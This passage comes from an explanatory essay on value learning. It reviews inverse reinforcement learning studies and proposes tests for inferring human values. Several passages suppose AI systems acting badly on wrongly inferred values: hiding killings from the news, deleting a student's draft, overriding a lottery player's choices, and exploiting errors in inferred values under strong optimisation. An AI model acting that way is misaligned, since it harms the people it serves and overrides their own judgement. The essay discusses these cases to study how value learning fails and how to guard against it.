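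Wentworth describes how this could go wrong on a large scale. An AI system shows people pictures of possible worlds and asks them to rank the worlds. People give low ranks to worlds where mass graves appear in the news, but fail to notice killings that the pictures don't show. The system may infer that people prefer that genocide stay out of the news. It could instead ask people to rank its possible actions, but then they would have to predict the consequences themselves. They may also lack the concepts to understand some actions, just as a premodern thinker had no concept of genetic engineering.

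Lang and Forré's methods correct for a rater's false beliefs about a robot hand, but they don't remove this difficulty. They assume that "the hand grasped the ball" can mean the same thing to the rater and the system. That is reasonable for grasping, and Wentworth thinks it is for trees too, because studying one tree helps any observer predict others. But the assumption fails when the woman wants her late grandmother's ghost to be at peace. If the system uses her picture of the world, it will plan around something that doesn't exist, and if it uses its own, her wish refers to nothing. More accurate modelling by the system doesn't help, because the error is in the woman's model, which designers can't choose.

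A model of the woman must also include her connections to the world, such as her years of contact with Sam, because what is inside her head does not determine whom her thoughts are about. In his postscripts, Lewis discusses Pierre, who knows London only as "Londres" and believes that it is pretty. If the same reports had reached him from Bristol, his brain could have been exactly the same, but his belief would have been about Bristol. Dennett makes a similar point about a thermostat, whose states concern a particular boiler only because someone connected it to that boiler. The woman's connections determine which person she cares about, but they may not determine what she means by "happy". A system with a better theory of psychology might distinguish Sam's mood from his satisfaction with his life, and find that a treatment would improve one and harm the other. She may never have considered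 the difference, and might form a preference only when the system asked her.

Wentworth took the problem's name from another writer, who replied that no general rule for matching one model to another could solve it, because the right match depends on the person's own preferences. People already have experience of valuing things that turn out not to exist. If the woman learns that there is no ghost, she might decide that keeping her grandmother's memory alive is what matters, or she might let the wish go. The writer recommends that a system learn how people, on reflection, think such cases should be handled. It should also use the beliefs they would endorse on reflection, and rely on its own better knowledge only as far as they would trust it.

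## Methods that recover part of what a person values

Designers can learn some of what people value without first settling what those values refer to. Drivers and the engineers of a navigation system mean much the same thing by a road, a minute or a steep hill, so the engineers can estimate how much drivers mind each of them. Methods for harder cases have to supply something these engineers could take for granted, such as the person's goal or beliefs about the world.

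### Routes learned from Google Maps trips

Barnes and colleagues (2023), in *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, estimated travellers' preferences from about 110 million trips on a road network with 200 million states. Rawat and Rust believe it is the largest published application of inverse reinforcement learning in the real world. The method has four steps:

1. Describe each stretch of road by features such as its predicted travel time, length, surface and speed limit.
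2. Start from an existing reward function, which penalises travel time and has hand-tuned penalties for things like U-turns and unpaved roads.
3. Work out which routes people would take under the current reward function, and compare them with the routes people took.
4. Raise the reward of roads that people used more than predicted, lower the reward of those they used less, and repeat from step 3.

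An ordinary search program can then find the route with the highest total reward to any destination.

Step 3 needs a planner. Barnes and colleagues got the best results by assuming that travellers weigh all the possibilities over the next ten stretches of road and follow the best route after that. They suspect that real travellers similarly think carefully about the near part of a journey and roughly about the rest.

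Rawat and Rust report the gain as a 16 to 24% improvement in route quality, measured by how often the recommended route exactly matched the one a person took. For driving worldwide, exact matches rose from 43% with the hand-tuned penalties to 50%, compared with 39% for recommending the fastest route. The 24% is for mopeds and other two-wheelers, where matches rose from 45% to 56%, but Barnes and colleagues had no worldwide data for these vehicles and tested them only in a small set of cities.

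The method works here largely because the engineers already know where each person is going, which is the hardest part of the answer. They only have to learn how people trade time against other things. Most drivers know roughly what a road is like before they take it, and their mistakes are seldom all in the same direction. The engineers also required every stretch of road to have a reward of zero or less, which rules out the reversed explanation that drivers like delays but plan so badly that they avoid them. Christiano had conceded that goal inference works for journeys like these.

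Even so, not all of the learned rewards reflect preferences. In Nottingham, the map wrongly marked one road as private because it had a gate, although the gate was never closed. Drivers used the road anyway, and the model learned a large bonus for that stretch, which offset the excessive penalty for using it. The bonus improved the recommendations by correcting for the map error, but it did not mean that drivers especially liked the road. Barnes and colleagues acknowledge that some of the rewards will not reflect what users really want.

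An exact match also shows only that the system recommended the route someone took. The trips came from people navigating with the app, so some may have taken a route because Google suggested it. If drivers habitually overlook a better road, matching them more closely makes the recommendations worse.

Economists sometimes use inferred preferences to predict what people would do under conditions that have never existed. Rawat and Rust describe a 2022 study of the Danish car market by Gillingham and colleagues. Denmark has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars, so there was little past variation in the tax to learn from. The researchers estimated what buyers wanted from their choices under the existing tax, then simulated the market under other tax rates. They concluded that a lower tax on new cars and a higher one on petrol would leave most citizens better off, raise more revenue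 and cut emissions. This conclusion assumes that buyers choose rationally, which can't be tested by simulation.

### Naming the biases in advance

If someone smokes every day but wishes to quit, a model that treats her as rational apart from random errors can predict her smoking very well and still be wrong about what she values. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) tried to avoid this by building specific departures from rationality into their model of how people plan. The model allows for false beliefs and hyperbolic discounting, and it distinguishes naive people, who don't foresee their own lapses, from sophisticated people, who do.

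In their main example, Alice sets out for a vegetarian café by the shortest route, which passes a donut shop. Suppose a donut is worth 10 to her when she eats it and −7 one step later, while the meal at the café is worth 4 and then 6. She divides the value of anything d steps away by 1 + d. When the donut shop is three steps away and the café five, she compares

Donut: 10/4 − 7/5 = 1.1

Café: 4/6 + 6/7 = 1.5

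and heads for the café. One step from the donut shop, she makes the comparison again:

Donut: 10/2 − 7/3 = 2.7

Café: 4/4 + 6/5 = 2.2

Now she goes in for a donut. Beth has the same tastes but knows that she would give in too, so she takes a seven-step detour that avoids the shop. She does this because even at that distance the meal is worth 4/8 + 6/9, or about 1.2, to her, slightly more than a donut. A model that explains mistakes only as random noise has to treat both routes as erratic.

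Evans and colleagues' algorithm evaluates many combinations of values, beliefs about which places are open, strength of discounting, naivety and noise. It calculates how probable the observed route would be under each combination, then uses Bayes' rule to update the probability of that combination. If Beth's detour passes a noodle shop that turns out to be closed, the algorithm also raises the probability that she wanted noodles and thought the shop was open. People given the same scene offered the same kinds of explanation. When they knew nothing about the person's tastes or knowledge, they mentioned false beliefs and simple preferences more often than temptation, and the model also ranked temptation below these two.

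In the most striking test, a person ate at the donut shop twice and at the vegetarian café once, after taking the long detour. A model without discounting inferred that the person preferred donuts. Evans and colleagues' model gave a 59% probability that the person preferred the café, because an effort to avoid temptation would explain the detour. Of 50 people who saw the same three trips, 27 (54%) agreed that the person preferred the café, which is weak evidence that the inference is natural. The study doesn't show that the inference is correct, because it compared the model with people's opinions and not with anyone's known preferences. Evans and colleagues say that finding a better standard is a priority.

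A bias that designers understand can make someone's values easier to infer. *Human irrationality* gives the example of a person standing near a dangerous hole, with one reward above and another below. A rational person moves away from the hole whatever the rewards are worth, so their behaviour doesn't show which reward is larger. An optimist takes the risk and goes for the larger one, which reveals their preference. But an observer who wrongly thought the optimist was rational could not sensibly explain the move.

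### Inferring goals from plans that fail

No list of biases is likely to be complete, but many mistakes happen because planning takes effort. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Tan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) replaces the list with a general limit on how far ahead people plan. In its model, a person looks ahead for a while, settles on a promising partial plan and carries it out, then plans again when the plan runs out or something unexpected happens.

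The observer's algorithm follows the same pattern:

1. Guess many combinations of a goal and a partial plan for reaching it.
2. As the person acts, give more weight to guesses whose plans match the actions and drop those that don't match.
3. Extend a guessed plan only when the person has reached the end of it.
4. If the remaining guesses fit badly, go back to the point where they went wrong and propose new ones.

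This saves a great deal of computation, because the algorithm never has to find the perfect plan for every possible goal.

One test of the algorithm uses a maze in which a player opens doors with single-use keys to collect one of three gems. In one game, the player spends the first key on a door that brings them nearer to the blue gem, without noticing that they need two more keys to reach it. After that mistake, they can no longer get the blue gem. The algorithm still infers that they wanted it, because someone who wanted a different gem would have had little reason to open that door.

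Eight people judged ten recorded games, six of which included a detour or a failure. Their judgements had a correlation of 0.89 with the algorithm's and 0.51 with those of a standard method based on Boltzmann rationality, even though the standard method had access to the games in advance. When a player turned back to fetch a forgotten key, the standard method kept favouring the wrong gem, because it assumes random noise that makes people quite likely to undo their own moves.

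Tan and colleagues also had five people play, with 30 games each in two settings. Three quarters of the way through a game, the algorithm's top guess was correct 79% of the time for the gems, compared with 33% for random guessing. In a game about spelling one of five words with blocks, it was correct 73% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. This is better evidence than agreement with onlookers, because it compares the inferred goal with the player's real one.

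However, the designers supplied the list of gems and words, so the method would still have assigned one of these labels to a player who wanted something else. Tan and colleagues point out that there is no end to the goals people can have, and that many are only steps towards others. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* has since extended this work from people who plan badly to people who are still learning to act well, with the limits described earlier.

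### Learning how a person plans

A system that assumes the wrong bias can do worse than one that assumes none. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline after several late nights. The student underestimated the work, but a system that explained the late nights by hyperbolic discounting might infer that the student enjoys them, and delete the draft so that the student could write it again.

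Shah and colleagues asked whether a neural network could learn the planner from data instead. Since Armstrong and Mindermann had proved that behaviour alone can't determine both a planner and a reward function, they needed further assumptions. They assumed throughout that a person plans in the same way in similar environments. On top of that, they tried two alternatives:

- **Some known rewards.** The designers know what the person wants in some tasks. They train the network to reproduce the person's behaviour in those tasks, given the surroundings and the reward function. They then fix the network and, in each new task, adjust the reward function until the network's output matches what the person does.
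- **Near-optimal planning.** The designers know none of the rewards but assume that the person plans fairly well. They first train the network to imitate a perfect simulated planner, and then adjust the planner and the reward functions together until they fit the person's behaviour.

The tests used simulated people in small grid worlds. Some were perfect planners, and others were short-sighted, overconfident, too cautious or prone to temptation. Each type had a version with random noise and one without. The main measure was the share of the available reward that a perfect planner would collect for the person using the inferred reward function. Shah and colleagues also rearranged the walls and checked how well each method predicted the person's moves.

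| Source of the planner | Reward collected, average over all types | Moves predicted correctly, perfect planner |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed to be perfect | 67.0% | 61.3% |
| Assumed to be Boltzmann-rational | 79.7% | 59.8% |
| Learned from tasks with known rewards | 89.5% | 62.0% |
| Learned, starting from a perfect planner | 86.4% | 63.6% |
| Learned, with no such starting point | 2.6% | 72.4% |

Learning the planner beat assuming one by about 7 to 23 percentage points. The last row of the table is the clearest experimental example of the central problem of value learning. Without the assumption that people plan fairly well, the network predicted moves better than any other method in the table but inferred almost useless values, so a designer choosing by predictions would have picked the worst method for learning what people value.

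All the methods in the table used a neural network that plans only approximately, which qualifies the gains over an assumed planner. When Shah and colleagues replaced the network with an exact perfect planner, inference for a perfect simulated person reached 98.1%, compared with 86.9% for the network trained on known rewards. The exact planner also did better for every biased person who acted without noise, although it wrongly assumed that they had no bias. But for a person who was perfect apart from noise, it reached only 8.7%. A learned planner is therefore safer when designers don't know what sort of mistakes to expect, but it planned less accurately in these tests.

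The method assumes that a person plans in the same way across tasks, which may not be true of real people. Someone can be cautious with money and reckless on a bicycle, so a planner learned from their financial choices would lead to wrong inferences about what they value when cycling. Shah and colleagues call the assumption strong, and suggest a compromise between assuming known biases and learning them entirely from data. Researchers now have far more data on human choices, such as the data used to train Centaur. But Centaur predicts choices directly and has no separate component for what the person values, so its accuracy is little evidence of whether this method would now succeed.

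### Inferring what a person believes about the world

A player who keeps crashing a simulated spacecraft may be planning well but with false beliefs about how the spacecraft handles. *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) assumes that such beliefs are the main source of error. It models people as Boltzmann-rational, but planning with their own, possibly false, beliefs about what each action does.

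Choices reveal only a combination of beliefs and values, so Reddy and colleagues began with tasks where they already knew what the person wanted. In the umbrella example, designers who know that A's dislike of getting wet is 30 can infer from A's choice that A puts the probability of rain at 0.1. They can then use that belief to interpret a different choice. If A will bring the washing in only when the effort is 0.8 or less, A's dislike of wet washing is 0.8 / 0.1 = 8. An observer who assumed that A knew the real probability of 0.3 would have inferred about 2.7.

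Their algorithm does the same for beliefs about how things move. It searches for the beliefs under which the person's actions in the known tasks would have made the most sense, then holds those beliefs fixed while it infers the goal in a new task. One known task isn't enough, because if someone only ever steers towards a single target, the algorithm can explain anything they do by supposing they think every action leads there. Several targets rule this out, because the same beliefs have to explain all the journeys. Assuming that people's beliefs resemble the real physics also helps.

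Reddy and colleagues tested the method with 12 people who played Lunar Lander. Each player had to land between two flags, which could be at any of nine sites. The players fired their engines as though gravity were weaker than it was, and the algorithm found that their actions made more sense in a slower version of the game. The researchers then used this finding in a system designed to help the players. When a player pressed a key, the system worked out where the player expected the spacecraft to go and chose the action that would take it there, without needing to know the landing site.

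With this help, players crashed significantly less often and landed successfully more often. On a scale from 1 to 7, their agreement with "my intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25. They also made 84 actions per minute instead of 18, which let them correct their course before the spacecraft tipped over.

The improvement is good evidence that the inferred beliefs were useful, but the players may not have held them. Reddy and colleagues note that a person can understand the physics perfectly and still plan with a simplified version, because the full version would take too long to work out. A player who merely reacts slowly might also look like one who thinks the game is slow. The difference hardly matters when a system is helping players land, but it would matter if the system tried to explain the physics to players who already understood it.

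The researchers tested reward inference only in simulation, where their method recovered accurate rewards. An algorithm that tried to learn beliefs and rewards together did much worse. They found that beliefs were usually too difficult to learn without known rewards, and for continuous tasks they described a person's beliefs with at most seven numbers. Describing a lottery player's beliefs about luck and money would take many more, and designers would first have to find some gambles where they knew exactly what he wanted. Lang and Forré's more recent work on raters, described earlier, starts instead with known beliefs and unknown values.

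### Inferring values from other values

People never get to act on most of what they care about, so even a method that interpreted every action correctly would miss most of it. De Font-Reaulx, for example, doesn't want a scorpion in his bedroom, but he has never had occasion to run away from one. He calls the task of predicting such values from a limited sample the value generalization problem. The problem grows as systems become more powerful. A music service only has to predict which songs people will like, while a system that could reshape a city would have to predict what people would think of things that have never happened.

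Statistics can solve part of the problem. Spotify predicts fairly well whether someone will like a band they have never heard, because it has data on the tastes of millions of other people. De Font-Reaulx doubts that this would work for very personal situations, and it can't work for events with no precedent. Yet people make such predictions easily. De Font-Reaulx has never met Emmanuel Macron's cousin but is confident that the cousin wouldn't want a scorpion in the bedroom, because a scorpion threatens health and nearly everyone values health.

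His proposal is to represent why a person values something. If o is an outcome, r(o) is how much the person values it for its own sake, and its total value is

V(o) = r(o) + the difference that o makes to other things the person values

The second term depends on the person's beliefs about what leads to what. In his example, Miriam gets a flu vaccination. Suppose having flu is worth −100 to her, and she thinks the vaccine lowers her risk from 10% to 2%. She expects to lose 10 without the vaccine and 2 with it, so the vaccination is worth 8 to her even if she gets nothing else from it. If she thought she was immune, it would be worth nothing.

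Standard inverse reinforcement learning could easily record the 8 as a reward for being vaccinated. That reward would give no basis for predicting that Miriam would avoid a colleague with a cough. A model that included her wish to avoid flu could predict this, and also that she would lose interest in the vaccine if it stopped working.

De Font-Reaulx supports the proposal with evidence from neuroscience that people weigh up options by their expected value, but reports no test of the proposal on actual people. A serious objection is that a system can't infer Miriam's other values from her vaccination without knowing her reason for it, and several reasons fit. She may want to protect her grandmother, or need a certificate for a trip abroad. Either reason could make the vaccine worth exactly 8 to her, but they would lead her to behave differently towards the coughing colleague. To choose between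 such reasons, De Font-Reaulx relies on prior knowledge of what people usually want. This works well for scorpions, about which most people agree, but less well when a person's values are unusual, so the confident prediction about Macron's cousin would be wrong if the cousin bred scorpions.

The formula also carries false beliefs from one value to another. De Font-Reaulx ends with the example of a smoker who values smoking only because he thinks it hardly affects his health. Suppose the pleasure is worth 5 to him and the damage to his health is really worth −20. Smoking is worth 5 according to his own beliefs, but would be worth −15 if they were accurate. A system with all of this information would still have to select which number to act on, and de Font-Reaulx leaves that question open.

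### Asking better questions

Much of the ambiguity in these examples comes from watching people without asking them anything. A system can often learn more by choosing questions to ask, especially if it can identify where its evidence is weak. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) applies this idea to robots that people teach by demonstration.

Someone showing a robot arm how to carry a mug of coffee may keep it well away from a laptop but forget to watch how close it comes to a person. Ordinary inference treats the carelessness as a preference, so it concludes that the teacher doesn't mind hot coffee near people. Merker and colleagues' method treats it as a gap to fill:

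1. Use the variation in the demonstrations to find out which features of the task the teacher controlled carefully and which they neglected. Have a language model judge which features, such as the distance to an apple, are irrelevant.
2. Keep what the demonstrations show about the careful features, discard what they show about the neglected ones, and assume that the irrelevant ones hardly matter.
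3. Show the teacher two possible movements, chosen so that the answer will reduce the remaining uncertainty as much as possible.
4. Tell the teacher which feature the robot is unsure about, and ask which movement they prefer.
5. Update the reward function with the Bradley-Terry rule, counting only the features that the teacher was asked to consider.

In simulations, steps 1 to 3 gave an average of 13% more reward than a standard questioning method after five questions, and 11% more after ten. The biggest advantage in any one setting was 31%, after four questions. In a study with 12 people, choosing questions this way improved the result significantly, and so did explaining the questions. Doing both helped more than the separate gains would suggest. The participants also found explained questions easier to answer.

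In this study, the researchers told participants what to aim for (keep the mug upright, close to the table, and away from the laptop and the person) and gave the system the correct list of neglected features. The results therefore show that people can use the method to convey an assigned goal more efficiently. They don't show that the method would reveal what someone privately wants or detect a concern missing from its list of features.

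Step 5 also introduces a new human model, in which people consider only the feature the robot asks about. If a participant ignores the request and picks the movement that keeps the mug upright, the robot will still treat the choice as evidence about distance to the person. Even when answers followed the request, explained questions helped at first and then made the results worse in simulations with one neglected feature, because answers about a single feature contain no information about how to balance it against the others. One participant said they weren't sure how much priority to give the feature they had been told to watch.

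Other kinds of evidence raise similar difficulties. The film viewer's choices alone didn't show how much more they liked thrillers than documentaries. The speed of those choices might help, if people decide faster when they have a stronger preference. But people can also choose quickly out of habit or slowly because they are distracted. Spoken explanations are richer, but people can only explain the reasons they are aware of. Each new source can help distinguish between explanations of the person's behaviour that fit the earlier evidence equally well, provided that designers have a reasonable account of how that source relates to what the person wants.

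### Writing the assumptions in

All of these methods work by adding normative assumptions about what counts as a value and what counts as a mistake. Google's engineers assumed that nobody enjoys a delay for its own sake. Shah and colleagues assumed that people plan fairly well, and Merker and colleagues used a language model to determine that the apple doesn't matter. These assumptions were modest because the tasks were narrow.

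In 2019, Armstrong published a research agenda for doing this deliberately and for a person's values as a whole. It starts from the mental models that people use when they think about a situation. Someone who imagines two versions of it, alike in all but one respect, and judges one to be better has what Armstrong calls a partial preference. The main normative assumption is that these inner judgements are what the person values, even when their behaviour doesn't follow them. The plan is roughly as follows:

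1. Collect a person's partial preferences, including those they would form if someone briefly described a new situation to them.
2. Extend each one to similar situations and put them all on a common scale, with more weight for those the person feels strongly about.
3. Adjust the weights according to the person's preferences about their own preferences.
4. Combine everything into one utility function.

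The lottery player might imagine a Friday with a ticket and a Friday without one, and judge the first to be more fun, with a strength of 2. He might also prefer to have the money at the end of the year, with a strength of 1.5. So far, the preference for the ticket is stronger. But if he also thinks that excitement shouldn't decide how he spends money, step 3 might halve the weight of the fun to 1, which would make the preference for saving stronger.

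Unlike the other methods, the agenda gives a system a reason to side with one of the man's wishes against another without assuming that he is rational or waiting for his behaviour to settle the matter. But the result depends heavily on whoever designs the procedure. Nothing about the man determines that his disapproval should halve the weight of the fun, and if it reduced the weight by only a fifth, the ticket would still win by 1.6 to 1.5. Armstrong accepts that there is no uniquely correct way to combine the preferences and aims for a result that is good enough.

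The agenda is a plan that no experiment has tested. Its first step requires finding judgements inside a person's head, where the parts are no better labelled than they were in the poker example. Designers who tried it now would mostly have to ask people what they think, and would again need a model of how people's answers relate to their thoughts.

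## What a partial solution would have to show

Researchers have used different measures to judge the methods they tested. Barnes and colleagues counted how often Google's routes matched the ones people took, Evans and colleagues compared their inferences with onlookers' opinions, and Tan and colleagues checked inferred goals against players' actual goals. A method can do well on one measure and badly on another, as when Shah and colleagues' network predicted moves best while inferring almost useless values. Six tests together would cover the main ways value learning can fail.

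| Test | Failure it can detect |
|---|---|
| Recover planted values from simulated people with unfamiliar biases | The human model works only for biases its designers expected |
| Predict behaviour after an intervention | The inferred values fit past behaviour but not new conditions |
| Reduce errors in values by improving the human model | Better models of people don't lead to better inferences |
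| Keep the true values among the candidates, and defer when candidates disagree | The system acts confidently on values that the evidence can't settle |
| Withstand optimisation | A search for the best option finds rare errors in the inferred values |
| Win the person's considered agreement | The method treats as mistakes things the person stands by, or the reverse |

### Recovering planted values

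Nobody can directly observe a real person's reward function, but designers can simulate people and choose a reward function for each. The following test is an illustration with invented results.

1. Write 800 simulated people, 100 for each of eight biases, and give each person a reward function.
2. Show the method's developers five of the biases. Withhold forgetting, failing to notice options, and anchoring.
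3. Record 200 choices by each person and have the method infer a reward function from them.
4. Move the person to new surroundings, where a perfect planner chooses for them using the inferred function.
5. Calculate the regret under the planted function, as a share of the most value the person could have had. Repeat with a baseline method that assumes people are Boltzmann-rational.

Suppose a simulated man values an evening with friends at 10, a film at 6 and working late at 1. If the method infers 5, 6 and 1, the planner picks the film and the regret is 40%. If it infers 30, 6 and 1, the planner picks the evening with friends and the regret is zero, even though the first number is three times the true value.

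| Bias | Regret, assuming rationality | Regret, method under test |
|---|---|---|
| Five known biases, average | 20% | 8% |
| Forgetting (withheld) | 24% | 15% |
| Failing to notice options (withheld) | 18% | 14% |
| Anchoring (withheld) | 10% | 30% |

The method cuts average regret from 19% to 12% across all eight biases, but raises it from 17% to 20% on the three withheld biases, so the withheld biases need separate scores. Testers should also decide beforehand how much worse than the baseline a method may do on any single bias.

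What a pass means depends on the score used. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* describes a range of measures, from matching only the person's best action to matching every reward. Hong and colleagues avoided regret because it depends on the environment. They point out that some environments greatly magnify small disagreements between two reward functions, so regret can't be bounded without knowing where the system will act. Testers should therefore use many new environments, including some designed to be difficult.

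Shah and colleagues came closest to passing, with the method built on the assumption that people plan fairly well, without any information about their biases. This is a partial pass because the method did better on average than the Boltzmann assumption, but only in small grid worlds.

### The limit of tests with planted values

We know what simulated people value only because someone programmed those values. Suppose a programmer creates a smoker who values smoking at 5 and the damage to her health at −20, but has a bias that makes her count later damage at a fifth of its value. She smokes because 5 − 4 = 1. A second programmer creates a smoker with no bias who values smoking at 5 and the damage at −4. She also smokes, for the same net value of 1. A system that helps both of them quit greatly benefits the first smoker but leaves the second worse off.

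More data might distinguish these two, but Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem implies that the second programmer could add to the reward function until the two smokers behaved identically in every situation. No method could then get both right, so the testers would have to leave one out, and in choosing which, they would decide what counts as a mistake before the test began. A pass is therefore evidence that a method works on people built as the testers imagine, but not that its definition of a mistake is right for real smokers.

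Psychologists with rival theories could each design some of the simulated people, which would show how much a method's score depends on one theory. Researchers can also give real people a goal, as Reddy and colleagues did with the game Lunar Lander. The researchers then know the goal and can observe real mistakes, but only within the game.

### Predicting behaviour after a change

Steinhardt proposes judging a latent variable by how well it predicts behaviour across many situations, including deliberately altered ones. Economists have run this test on real populations by fitting a model to existing behaviour, forecasting the effect of a change, and comparing the forecast with what people then did.

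In the early 1970s, the San Francisco area was building an electric railway called BART. Planners usually forecast travel with gravity models, which divide a city into zones and assume that travel between two zones rises with their size and falls with travel time. The economist Daniel McFadden thought these models were too coarse to predict demand for a new kind of transport. As he recalls in ACCESS Magazine, his team surveyed individual travellers in 1972 and 1973 and modelled their choices from details of each trip, such as waiting time and distance to a stop.

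McFadden's model uses the same formula for choice probabilities as Boltzmann rationality, so it can forecast demand for a new option from an estimate of that option's value. Suppose driving is worth 2 to commuters and the bus 0. The exponentials of these values are 7.39 and 1, so 88% drive and 12% take the bus. If a new train's cost and convenience make it worth −0.6, its exponential is 0.55, and its share is 0.55 / (7.39 + 1 + 0.55), or about 6%.

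The official forecast put BART's share of work trips at about 15%. McFadden's team forecast 6.3%, and the actual share in 1975 was 6.2%. BART's own initial forecast of total ridership in 1975 was 258,500 riders, nearly double the actual 131,400, according to another article in ACCESS Magazine (2016).

McFadden says that his team was partly "right for the wrong reasons". They overestimated how far people would walk to public transport, and how many would still take the bus once BART was running. The formula itself can lead to overestimates of bus use. In the example above, it predicts that the train will attract 6% of drivers and 6% of bus passengers, which is too few bus passengers if they are more likely to switch than drivers. Errors in opposite directions can cancel out, so an accurate forecast of one total is weaker evidence than it looks.

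In *Using a Social Experiment to Validate a Dynamic Behavioral Model*, Todd and Wolpin (2003) tested a model against more detailed results. In 1997, Mexico began a programme called PROGRESA that paid poor families whose children attended school regularly. To evaluate it, officials randomly assigned 506 rural villages to receive the programme or serve as controls. The average payment, most of it for schooling, was about a quarter of a family's income.

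Todd and Wolpin modelled how parents decide whether to have another child and whether each child goes to school, works or stays at home. They fitted the model only to families who had received no subsidy, either because they lived in control villages or because the programme had not yet begun. Schooling had no direct cost that varied between families, so they used differences in children's wages, which a family gives up when it sends a child to school. If the child could earn 300 pesos and the subsidy is 200, school costs the family about as much as it would cost an unsubsidised family whose child could earn 100.

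For girls aged 12 to 15 in the subsidised villages, the model predicted that attendance would rise by 10.1 percentage points, and the experiment gave estimates of 7.9 to 10.3 points, depending on the comparison. For boys, the model predicted a similar rise, but the measured effect was smaller and usually not statistically significant. Among children who had finished sixth grade but were behind in school, the model overestimated attendance by 7.2 points for girls and 8.4 for boys, though the experiment measured the effect on this group imprecisely. The published version, *Assessing the Impact of a School Subsidy Program in Mexico* (Wolpin and Todd, 2006), also compares the experiment's results with predictions from a model fitted without post-programme data.

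Forecasts like these can also be evidence against a particular account of how people plan. Todd and Wolpin cite an earlier study in which Keane and Wolpin fitted models to the careers of men aged 16 to 26 and then forecast their jobs and wages at later ages. A model that assumed the men ignored the future produced implausible forecasts.

Models from economics have therefore passed this test for some specific changes, which is good evidence that they captured something stable about how people respond to costs. But Todd and Wolpin also used their model to compare untried policies, such as a bonus of 30,000 pesos for finishing ninth grade, and the experiment provides much less support for those forecasts.

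Accurate forecasting also doesn't show that the inferred values are right. In Todd and Wolpin's model, parents value their children's schooling directly. Suppose a mother assigns a value of 16 to her daughter getting a better job, but thinks school has only a 50% chance of leading to one. The model would treat her as valuing school itself at 8. If the daughter's wage is worth 10, the model correctly predicts that a subsidy worth 3 will persuade the mother to send her to school. It would not predict that the mother would also send her without a subsidy if a teacher convinced her that the chance was 80%.

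Steinhardt expects a model that predicts a person's actions well across many altered situations to be right about any part of their values that could lead to an action in one of those situations. That would include the mother's hopes for her daughter if some of the alterations changed the mother's beliefs. But this depends on the model having the right planner, because no intervention can distinguish the correct planner and reward function from the same pair with both reversed. The test also cannot detect a value that never affects behaviour, such as a wish for strangers one will never meet to be happy.

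### Improving the human model

If better models of people reliably led to more accurate inferences about their values, designers could make progress without a perfect model. To test this, researchers would infer values using increasingly accurate human models and plot the error in the inferred values against the error in the model. Hong and colleagues ran this test with simulated biases and with a policy that imitated ten real players, and found that the error in the inferred values shrank as the error in the model did.

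Their series blended the correct human policy into a nearly optimal one. In practice, researchers discover biases one at a time, and the inferred values can become less accurate along the way. Suppose a woman values being fit at 10. A gym course has a 40% chance of making her fit, but she thinks the chance is 80%. She also counts future benefits at half their value, so she will put in effort worth up to 10 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 4.

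| Biases in the human model | Inferred value of being fit |
|---|---|
| None | 4 / 0.4 = 10 |
| Present bias | 4 / (0.4 × 0.5) = 20 |
| Present bias and overconfidence | 4 / (0.8 × 0.5) = 10 |

The model without biases gets the right answer by luck, because her two biases cancel out. Adding only the present bias makes the model describe her better but doubles the value it infers. A convincing test would therefore use the models researchers actually build, in the order they build them. Passing would be a reason to invest in better human models, but the error could still level off well above zero. Hong and colleagues' result partly passes this test, in simple tasks with one unknown number each.

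### Deferring when the candidates disagree

Assigning probabilities to several candidate reward functions doesn't by itself prevent a system from making confident mistakes. *Future directions for ambitious value learning*, a post in the same series as Steinhardt's, explains that once the system has learned all it can, it maximises the average of the remaining candidates, which is again a single function.

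Given the lottery player's choices, "play" has a probability of 49%, and the two candidates in which he only wants money have a combined 51%. The ticket is worth 3 to him under "play" and 1 otherwise, so its average value is 0.49 × 3 + 0.51 × 1 = 1.98. Keeping the cash is worth 2. A system that maximises average value would therefore stop him from buying tickets, for an expected gain of 0.02 a week and a 49% chance of making him worse off by 1. It would do better to ask him or let him choose.

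Simulated people with planted values also suit this test. Testers can record how often the system still gives the planted function a reasonable probability at the end, and how often it defers when the candidate functions favour different actions. They also need to penalize deferrals, since a system that asks about everything would otherwise get a perfect score.

Keeping the true values among the candidates is harder. Suppose the man buys his tickets to support a friend who runs the village shop. Every candidate on the system's list implies that he would prefer to pay less for the same ticket, so the system has no reason to ask him before ordering from a cheaper website. Testers should include some values that the developers didn't list. A pass would show that the system can recognise its own uncertainty in cases like those tested, but not that its list is broad enough for real people.

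Existing methods meet parts of this requirement. Merker and colleagues' robot asks about features that its teacher neglected, but the researchers gave it the correct list of those features. The imitator that Cohen and colleagues studied asks for help and comes with proven safety properties, but it copies people without inferring what they value.

### Withstanding optimisation

Inferred values can be accurate for typical options and badly wrong for a few rare ones. To find out whether this matters, testers can have a planner pick the option with the highest inferred value from larger and larger sets, and measure the planted value of each pick. If the planted value starts to fall as the sets grow, the planner has begun to exploit errors in the inferred values.

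*Future directions for ambitious value learning* discusses mild optimisation, which limits the damage by searching less hard. Its main example is the quantilizer, a system that picks at random from the top few per cent of options. In the earlier example of a flawed approval model, one answer in 1,000 was worthless but scored higher than all the others. A quantilizer using that model would get these results:

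| Picks at random from | Chance of a worthless answer | Average value, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Top 50% | 0.2% | 7.5 |
| Top 10% | 1% | 9.4 |
| Top 1% | 10% | 9.0 |
| Top 0.1% | 100% | 0 |

Picking from the top 10% of answers makes any kind of answer at most ten times as common as it was among all the answers. Disastrous answers therefore stay rare if they were very rare to begin with. But the best percentage to use depends on how rare they were, which the designers don't know.

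Passing the test would be evidence only about searches no stronger than the one tested, since a more capable system might find errors that the testers' planner missed. The post presents mild optimisation as a direction for research and reports no results. Google's route planner searches for the best route under its learned rewards, but its agreement with the routes people took is weak evidence about the value of a route that nobody took.

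### Agreement after reflection

Only real people can say whether they accept a method's account of their mistakes. The lottery player could learn the true odds, take a week to think, and then say whether he agrees that he buys tickets for fun. But he may agree only because the system suggested it.

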